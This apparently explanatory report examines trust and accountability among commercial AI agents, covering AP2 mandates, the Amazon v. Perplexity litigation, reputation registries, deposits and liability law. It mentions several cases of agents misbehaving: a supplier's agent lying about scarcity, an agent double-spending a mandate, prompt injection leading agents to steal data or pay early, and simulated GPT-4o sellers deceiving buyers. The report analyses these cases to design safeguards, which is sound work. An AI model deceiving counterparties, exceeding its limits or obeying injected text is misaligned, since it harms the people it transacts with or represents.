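UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 can work within, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the whole checkout with the merchant's signature. The merchant signs first and the buyer's signature covers the merchant's, so neither side can later attach its approval to different terms. The Payment Mandate contains only the checkout's fingerprint, so the payment companies don't need to learn what the buyer bought. AP2 requires a type of signature with a random element, which stops them from working out the contents by computing the fingerprints of likely orders.

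A manager who will be away can sign "open" mandates in advance. These set limits on the purchase and include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that order. Whoever checks the purchase receives both sets and confirms that the order is within the limits.

The manager's signature may be weaker evidence than it appears. AP2 lets a verifier accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list instead of one made with the user's own credential. In that case, the record proves only that the provider vouched for the manager's approval, so the retailer could still dispute whether she gave it.

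### Fifty boxes for at most $1,000

Suppose the manager signs open mandates on Monday morning for no more than 50 boxes and a total of no more than $1,000. The supplier offers 50 boxes at $18 each, and the retailer's agent accepts. The record looks like this:

```
Open mandates     (manager's key)    at most 50 boxes, at most $1,000
Checkout          (supplier's key)   50 boxes at $18, total $900
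Closed checkout   (agent's key)      approves this checkout
Closed payment    (agent's key)      pays $900 for this checkout
```

Some attempts to cheat either side would then fail or leave evidence, while others would not:

| What goes wrong | Does the record expose it? |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $1,150 | Yes. The credential provider sees that the payment exceeds the limit. |
| The agent orders 80 boxes for $950 | Yes. The order exceeds the limit of 50 boxes. |
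| The supplier changes the price to $990 after the agent approves $900 | Yes. The hash no longer matches. |
| The supplier denies offering 50 boxes | Yes. Its signature is on the checkout. |
| The supplier ships 30 boxes | Only in part. The record shows what it owed, not what it sent. |
| The boxes contain faulty goods | No |
| The supplier falsely claims that these are its last 50 boxes | No |

The supplier itself must check the 50-box limit, although it gains from a larger order. It might ignore the limit, but anyone who later obtained the mandates could repeat the check and discover the violation.

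AP2's checks would not catch the false claim of scarcity. Suppose the retailer's agent had planned to offer $850, but paid $900 after the supplier's agent wrote that only 50 boxes were left and another buyer was interested. The lie cost the retailer $50, yet the payment was well within its limit and every signature was valid. The claim about stock was made in conversation, so it does not appear in the mandates. If the supplier had included it in the signed checkout, the retailer could prove that the supplier made the claim, but not that it was false. AP2 makes merchants responsible for the accuracy of their inventory, but does not verify it.

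A lower cap would limit such losses at the risk of missing a good deal. An $860 cap would have prevented the agent from paying $900, but it would also have ruled out a supplier whose lowest acceptable price was $880.

The manager can keep the cap from helping the supplier bargain by putting it in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider. AP2 requires the agent to reveal only the limits that each check needs, so the mandates don't have to expose the retailer's budget to the supplier. The agent could still mention $1,000 when the supplier asks, as many of the weaker buyers did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

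The agent might also try to spend the same $1,000 twice, with two suppliers. AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Each supplier sees only its own order, so a credential provider that handled both payments could more easily detect the double spending.

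If the retailer disputes the purchase, an investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout, verifies both mandates against it, and confirms that each receipt matches its mandate. If everything matches, the record is evidence of what the manager approved and what each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify who should judge the dispute or how long anyone must keep the documents. The credential provider and payment processor can supply the Payment Mandate, but the order must come from the retailer's agent or the supplier. Neither can alter the order without changing its hash, though either might claim to have lost it.

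A mandate also covers only one shopping agent. AP2's designers think one agent could pass a mandate to another, but left this out of the current version. If the retailer's agent passed the purchase to a specialist buying agent, the record could not yet show in a standard way that the manager's limits still applied.

### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

AP2 assumes that the merchant is willing to deal with the agent. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over an agent that Amazon objects to. The assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, can search Amazon's store and buy things through a customer's account. Amazon can tell whose account it is because the customer has logged in, and the customer has asked the assistant to shop. The companies disagree about whether Amazon is also entitled to know that a program is doing the shopping.

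Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same string as Google Chrome. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, states that Perplexity refused in August 2025 to identify its agent. Amazon then blocked Comet, and according to the letter, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block.

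Amazon argues that it cannot protect customers from a faulty or hijacked agent unless it can recognise one. Kaba cited reports that planted instructions could make Comet steal data, and added that the agent might miss a better price or the option to combine deliveries. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

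*Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* reports Perplexity's reply that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity's claims that passwords stay on the customer's device and that Amazon mainly wants to show people advertisements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, warned in a brief supporting Perplexity that Amazon's reading of anti-hacking law would let companies veto the tools people use to visit public websites.

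Browser history gives Perplexity's position some support. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that browsers have long imitated each other's user-agent strings because websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's string includes the names of older rivals' software. The post also points out that Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore. Amazon's interests therefore differ from those of a customer who wants the best product, and identification would help Amazon exclude an agent that serves the customer well as easily as a dangerous one.

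Amazon still has a reasonable case for asking agents to identify themselves. If a planted instruction in a product description made an agent buy the wrong item, knowing that a program placed the order would help Amazon find the cause. But Amazon could block an agent even if it identifies itself.

Cryptography would not settle this disagreement. A signed identity could replace the user-agent string, which any program can copy, and would help an agent that wanted Amazon to recognise it. But an agent that wanted to pass as a person could omit the signature and look like an ordinary browser. Amazon could expose it only by demanding proof from everyone. OAuth tokens would let customers limit what an agent could do, but Amazon would have to issue them, and a platform that doesn't want outside agents has little reason to.

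The courts have so far decided a narrower question, namely who is accessing a store when a customer's agent logs in. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises the court's view that an agent may break the law by entering accounts against a website's wishes, even with the user's permission. Courts suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect, and the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer. Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's machine, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the customer was the one accessing the store.

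The court limited its ruling to these facts and this kind of law, as McCarthy emphasises in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The ruling therefore did not establish that agents may hide what they are. An agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's servers might get a different result. In a footnote, the court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

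Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

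Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In an earlier case, LinkedIn could not use the anti-hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon may find it harder to bring a contract claim against Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to the customers who use them, not to companies such as Perplexity. On that reading, the customer breaks the contract by sending an unidentified agent into the store.

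## Testing, reputation, deposits and liability, 2025 to 2026

A supplier can sign its Agent Card, present a valid token, honour every mandate and still claim to have 50 boxes when it has 30. To discourage such false claims, a buyer or marketplace has to raise the chance of detecting them or the penalty for making them.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the reasons for relying on another agent into six groups:

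| Model | What the retailer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, such as an auditor's certificate | The issuer may be careless, or the certificate may outlast the good conduct |
| Claim | The supplier's own Agent Card | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that an action or computation took place | A correct computation can still serve a bad purpose |
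| Stake | A deposit that the supplier loses for misconduct | Cheating may bring in more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Raters can lie, and suppliers can change their names |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Limits also get in the way of honest work |

A2A relies mostly on claims and constraints, and AP2 on credentials, proofs and constraints. Hu and Rong conclude that no single trust model is enough, and recommend requiring stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. For example, an Agent Card might do for a stock enquiry, but a large payment would require proof and a substantial deposit. They compared the designs but did not test them.

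### Evidence behind a claim

Mittal's proposed Trust Layer would add optional fields to Agent Cards and MCP tool descriptions, and create a public log of test results and past performance. So far it exists only as a design and a simulation.

The new fields would replace a list of skills with claims about measured performance. An agent that summarises contract clauses might state that it is right about 91 per cent of the time on a named benchmark, that it is less accurate on long documents, and that the figure applies to version 3.2 and expires after 30 days. A supplier could report that it delivered 92 per cent of last quarter's 400 orders on time. Anyone can invent such numbers, so the most important field is the supporting evidence, which an unreliable supplier would find harder to fake.

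A buyer can also test a provider with a task whose answer it already knows. This works well for contract clauses and requires one extra call to each new provider. It works less well for boxes, where the nearest equivalent is a trial order. A supplier that delivers two boxes on time may still be unable to deliver 50, and one that recognises a trial order may take unusual care over it.

An independent tester could run tests once and sign the result, called an attestation, so that each buyer doesn't have to repeat them. Mittal wants testers to work like notaries. They would publish the benchmark and a full transcript so that others could rerun the test, and would post a bond that a harmed buyer could claim if the results were inflated. This should expose a tester that makes up results, but it is less effective against one that picks easy questions for a paying client. If nobody can repeat the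 test, buyers still have to trust the tester.

The last part of the design is a reputation that expires. Old ratings and test results stop counting after a set time, and a change to the model behind an agent cancels the earlier evidence at once. However, a provider that switches to a cheaper model has little reason to announce it, so buyers may have to wait until the evidence expires or the results get worse.

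Tests can also help a supplier that sincerely overrates itself, because a failed test reveals the mistake.

### When honesty pays

Let *g* be the one-time gain from a false claim and *c* the extra cost of keeping it up through tests and later dealings. Let *h* be what an honest supplier pays to prove its reliability. Mittal shows that reliable and unreliable suppliers will advertise differently under these conditions:

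```
If proof is free:       c > g
If proof costs h:       h ≤ g   and   h + c > g
```

In the earlier example, the retailer would pay a reliable supplier $92 and an unreliable one $55, so *g* is $37. If a certificate costs a reliable supplier $10 per order, faking it must cost an unreliable supplier more than $37 in total to deter faking. If the certificate costs a reliable supplier $40 per order, that supplier will do without it.

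Reputation adds to *c* because a supplier caught lying loses the higher price on later orders. Mittal gives the size of this loss as roughly

```
c = p × g × d / (1 − d)
```

where *p* is the chance of detection and *d* is what a dollar due one order from now is worth to the supplier today. A supplier that expects many more orders has a high *d*. The table compares *c* with the $37 gain, and adds the deposit that would be needed if reputation played no part, which is *g* divided by *p*.

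| Chance of detection | *c* when *d* = 0.9 | *c* when *d* = 0.5 | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $17 | $2 | $740 |
| 10% | $33 | $4 | $370 |
| 20% | $67 | $7 | $185 |
| 50% | $167 | $19 | $74 |

When *d* is 0.9, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 11 per cent, but when *d* is 0.5, even certain detection would only cancel the gain. Reputation therefore does little to restrain a supplier that expects to leave the market soon.

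The formula also assumes that the supplier has a higher price to lose, which is true of a reliable supplier tempted to cut corners. But a supplier that can never fill more than 55 per cent of its orders will get $55 after it is caught, the same price it would have got by being honest from the start. Detection deters that supplier only if it leaves the supplier worse off than honesty would, for example through expulsion from the market or the loss of a deposit.

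### How reputations fail

A good reputation brings a supplier larger orders, which increase both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the decision whether to cheat as a comparison between the future profits from staying honest and the proceeds of cheating once and starting again.

Suppose a supplier's reputation is worth $25,000 in future profits, and a retailer has just paid it $20,000 in advance. If the supplier could never trade again, keeping the money without delivering would leave it $5,000 worse off. But if it can reopen under a new name for $50 and expect $10,000 in future profits, cheating leaves it $4,950 better off. Gatta and colleagues emphasise that restarting also takes time, because the supplier has to win back customers, so a marketplace can discourage this kind of cheating by keeping newcomers'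 orders small, although that also holds back honest newcomers.

Suppliers may let standards slip even if they can't start again under a new name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before sellers left the site. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes another tactic, in which a supplier earns an excellent record by accepting only easy jobs. Fifty perfect deliveries of two boxes each are weak evidence that a supplier can deliver 50 boxes in one order.

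Ratings can be false too. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built a rating service called Cairn and simulated attacks on it. Cairn pulls an agent's score towards a neutral 0.5 when there is little evidence, so one terrible rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46. When the raters were honest, scores were within about 0.02 of agents' true accuracy on average. Cairn withstood slander while the slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, it flagged nearly all the honest agents as bad.

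Cairn halves the weight of each rating every three days. Ten perfect ratings give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.72 after three days without new ratings and 0.56 after nine. This helps catch agents that turn bad after a good start, and Cairn flagged 95 per cent of them in the simulation. But the retailer's supplier, with one perfect rating a week, would never have enough recent evidence for Cairn to recommend it by default.

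Avoiding badly rated agents can also limit the evidence against them. When simulated agents used only well-rated partners, they dealt with liars too rarely to produce the ratings that would expose them. The detection score was 0.07, compared with 1.00 under random selection. A marketplace therefore needs some buyers, or paid testers, to keep checking doubtful suppliers.

Rating the raters helps, but they can manipulate those ratings too. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) shows that under a simple rule, an agent can stay in good standing indefinitely by filing one true report for every two false ones. If each false report counts three times, the standing of a rater that is wrong half the time falls to 0.25 but no lower, however many false reports it files.

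*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits the influence of a group of accounts by passing trust through fixed-capacity links between agents. If a dishonest supplier creates a thousand fake customers that vouch for each other, the trust that honest agents have extended to the group does not increase. New suppliers then need an introduction from someone others already trust.

### ERC-8004's three registries

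ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, presented it as an extension of A2A, which they thought "assumes trust between Server Agent and Client Agent". It has three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a permanent number linked to a file that describes it, often with the address of its Agent Card.
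- The **reputation registry** stores ratings from other accounts.
- The **validation registry** records checks of particular pieces of work. A validator might rerun a job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof.

In early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent had to authorise each client before the client could rate it. *ERC-8004* acknowledges that this only partly prevents fake ratings, since an agent could authorise clients it had invented. An agent could also refuse to authorise an unhappy client. The version now in use lets any account rate an agent except the agent's owner and operators.

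Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They counted about 173,000 registered agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
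| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

One extra top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts ratings far outside that range, so a single rating of about −155,000 could have reduced the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero.

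The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. This suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it, because a platform might fund its users' accounts for innocent reasons. However, the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another. The validation registry, which would have provided the strongest evidence about agents' work, was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains.

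In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but 2 per cent of the ratings, while Base had 11 per cent of the identities and 79 per cent of the ratings. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than Xiong and colleagues' totals from nearly three months earlier, so the two studies evidently counted differently. These counts also don't show how many agents do useful work.

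Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, capping each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. The transaction requirement may add little protection when payments are tiny. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million agent payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5 cents each. A supplier that pays itself through fake customers also gets the money back, so it loses only the fees.

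### Deposits and the question of fault

ERC-8004 leaves deposits to other protocols. A contributor to the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* argued that any single deposit scheme would be too restrictive for the many uses of agents.

Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew whether their goods were high or low quality, but buyers found out only after paying. In some runs, sellers could back a listing with a deposit, and a buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge the listing. If the goods were worse than advertised, the buyer received the deposit.

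Suppose high-quality goods sell for $10 and cost the seller $7, while low-quality goods cost $3. An honest seller of high-quality goods makes $3 per item, and one that passes off low-quality goods as high-quality makes $7. With an $8 deposit, a successful challenge turns that $7 profit into a $1 loss. In the simulation, sellers exploited the weaknesses of a ratings-only market and deceived buyers less when deposits were available. GPT-4o is an old model, but the incentive does not depend on which model the seller uses.

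Every challenge in this market revealed the true quality of the goods, but real disputes are rarely that simple. A carrier's receipt can usually show whether 50 boxes arrived by Friday, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an agent summarised a contract well. Rerunning the job doesn't settle the dispute, because a language model can give two different answers that are equally good. A vote among several models doesn't settle it either, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

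Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a related proposal in which a client places its payment in escrow and a named evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. Someone still has to choose the evaluator and make sure neither side has bribed it.

Wrong verdicts also increase the deposit needed to deter lying. If 5 per cent of lies are detected, a deposit must exceed $740 to cancel a $37 gain from lying. If the evaluator also rules against 1 per cent of honest suppliers, honesty reduces the risk of losing the deposit by only 4 percentage points, so the deposit must exceed $925. An honest supplier then loses more than $9 per order on average, besides having its money tied up.

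Hu and Rong describe a related dilemma. Suppliers who lose deposits only for deliberate lies have no reason to avoid careless mistakes, but honest suppliers may stay away if they can also lose deposits for accidents. Large deposits also favour rich companies, and a supplier can spread its risk across many small accounts. A reasonable compromise is to limit forfeiture to facts both sides defined in advance, such as a delivery date, and to handle quality disputes through partial refunds and ratings.

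*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes linking every agent to a human or corporate owner, which would make it harder for an agent to return under a new name. It also suggests that a marketplace could automatically freeze an agent's deposit and revoke its credentials after a breach. That might stop a fraud in progress, but it could also ruin a supplier that missed a delivery because its lorry broke down, so suppliers would need a quick way to appeal.

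Who can hear the appeal depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The membership rules of a shared marketplace can name an arbitrator, but two strangers on the open internet have to agree on one before the order or rely on the courts.

### When a company is bound by its agent

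A program is not a legal person, so if anyone owes the retailer 50 boxes, it is the supplier. The supplier usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that no person was involved. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

The supplier whose agent accepted an order for 50 boxes despite a private limit of 20 may still be bound by the order. If a human sales clerk had accepted it, a common-law court would ask whether the supplier had given the retailer good reason to think the clerk could take such orders. An offer of "up to 50 boxes" in the supplier's Agent Card would be strong evidence that it had. A limit would not normally help the supplier unless the retailer had seen it, so suppliers have a legal as well as a technical reason to publish signed limits. The law is less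 settled for software than for clerks, but a court may reach the same result by treating the program's message as the supplier's own.

Companies can also be liable for false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said, found the airline negligent and awarded the passenger about C$650. The decision does not bind other courts, which may be less sympathetic to a company buying stock than to a bereaved passenger. Courts also tend to treat vague praise, such as "the most effective tool", differently from a definite claim about stock.

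Fault matters less when a supplier breaks a promise. A buyer who sues over missing boxes normally has to show what the supplier agreed to and that it did not deliver, but not what it intended. This is close to Singh's idea of a public commitment, with a court added that can order payment. Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on what someone knew.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge mattered when a program made a trade. After a fault on Quoine's currency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended, found no attempt to exploit such a mistake, and ruled for B2C2. This approach is harder to apply to a language model that invents a stock figure than to a program that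 follows fixed rules, because the model's developers may not have foreseen the statement.

### Records for a dispute

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends linking each type of claim to its own evidence, such as a transaction record for a payment and a signed delivery receipt for a service. For the retailer's missing boxes, a court or arbitrator might need the following:

| Question | Record | Who is likely to hold it |
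|---|---|---|
| What did the supplier promise? | Monday's messages and the Agent Card as it stood then | Both sides |
| Could its agent accept the order? | The limits in force, and proof of whether the retailer saw them | Mainly the supplier |
| Was the stock figure false? | Warehouse records for Monday | The supplier |
| Was it a lie? | The agent's instructions and the data it had read | The supplier |
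| Did the boxes arrive? | A signed delivery receipt | The carrier |
| Why did the retailer pay? | A log of which message prompted the payment | The retailer |

The supplier holds most of the evidence that could distinguish a lie from an error. The retailer's contract could require the supplier to send a hash of its agent's logs at the end of each day. The hash would not reveal the supplier's lowest price or other secrets, but if a dispute arose, the supplier could not alter the logs without detection. The supplier could still have logged a false figure originally, so an arbitrator may also want records from the carrier or an auditor.

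### Matching the remedy to the failure

For the failures described so far, these are the remedies and the costs of choosing the wrong one:

| Failure | What helps | What a wrong diagnosis wastes or harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Misunderstanding**, such as two readings of "by Friday" | Separate fields for dispatch and arrival, and repeating the terms before payment | Taking the supplier's deposit punishes an honest partner and leaves the wording unclear |
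| **Honest error**, such as an out-of-date stock figure | Test tasks, fresh data, expiry dates and an easy way to correct a claim | Heavy penalties drive away suppliers that did not know they were wrong, and discourage others from admitting mistakes |
| **False claim**, such as 50 boxes when the supplier knows it has 30 | Inspection, evidence from third parties, deposits and liability for misstatements | A clearer schema gives the liar a tidier place to put the false number |
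| **Broken promise**, such as selling the boxes to a higher bidder on Thursday | Payment on delivery, an agreed price for withdrawing, and a contract that someone can enforce | A check of Monday's stock finds nothing wrong, because the promise was sincere when the supplier made it |
| **Unauthorised act**, such as accepting 50 boxes with a limit of 20 | Signed limits that the other side can check before relying on the order | Tests of the agent's honesty miss the problem, because it may have meant every word |
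| **Injected instruction**, such as supplier text that makes the retailer's agent pay early | Separating data from orders, narrow permissions, and approval screens that show the original terms | Blaming the retailer's agent for dishonesty damages the victim's reputation and leaves the attacker free to try again |
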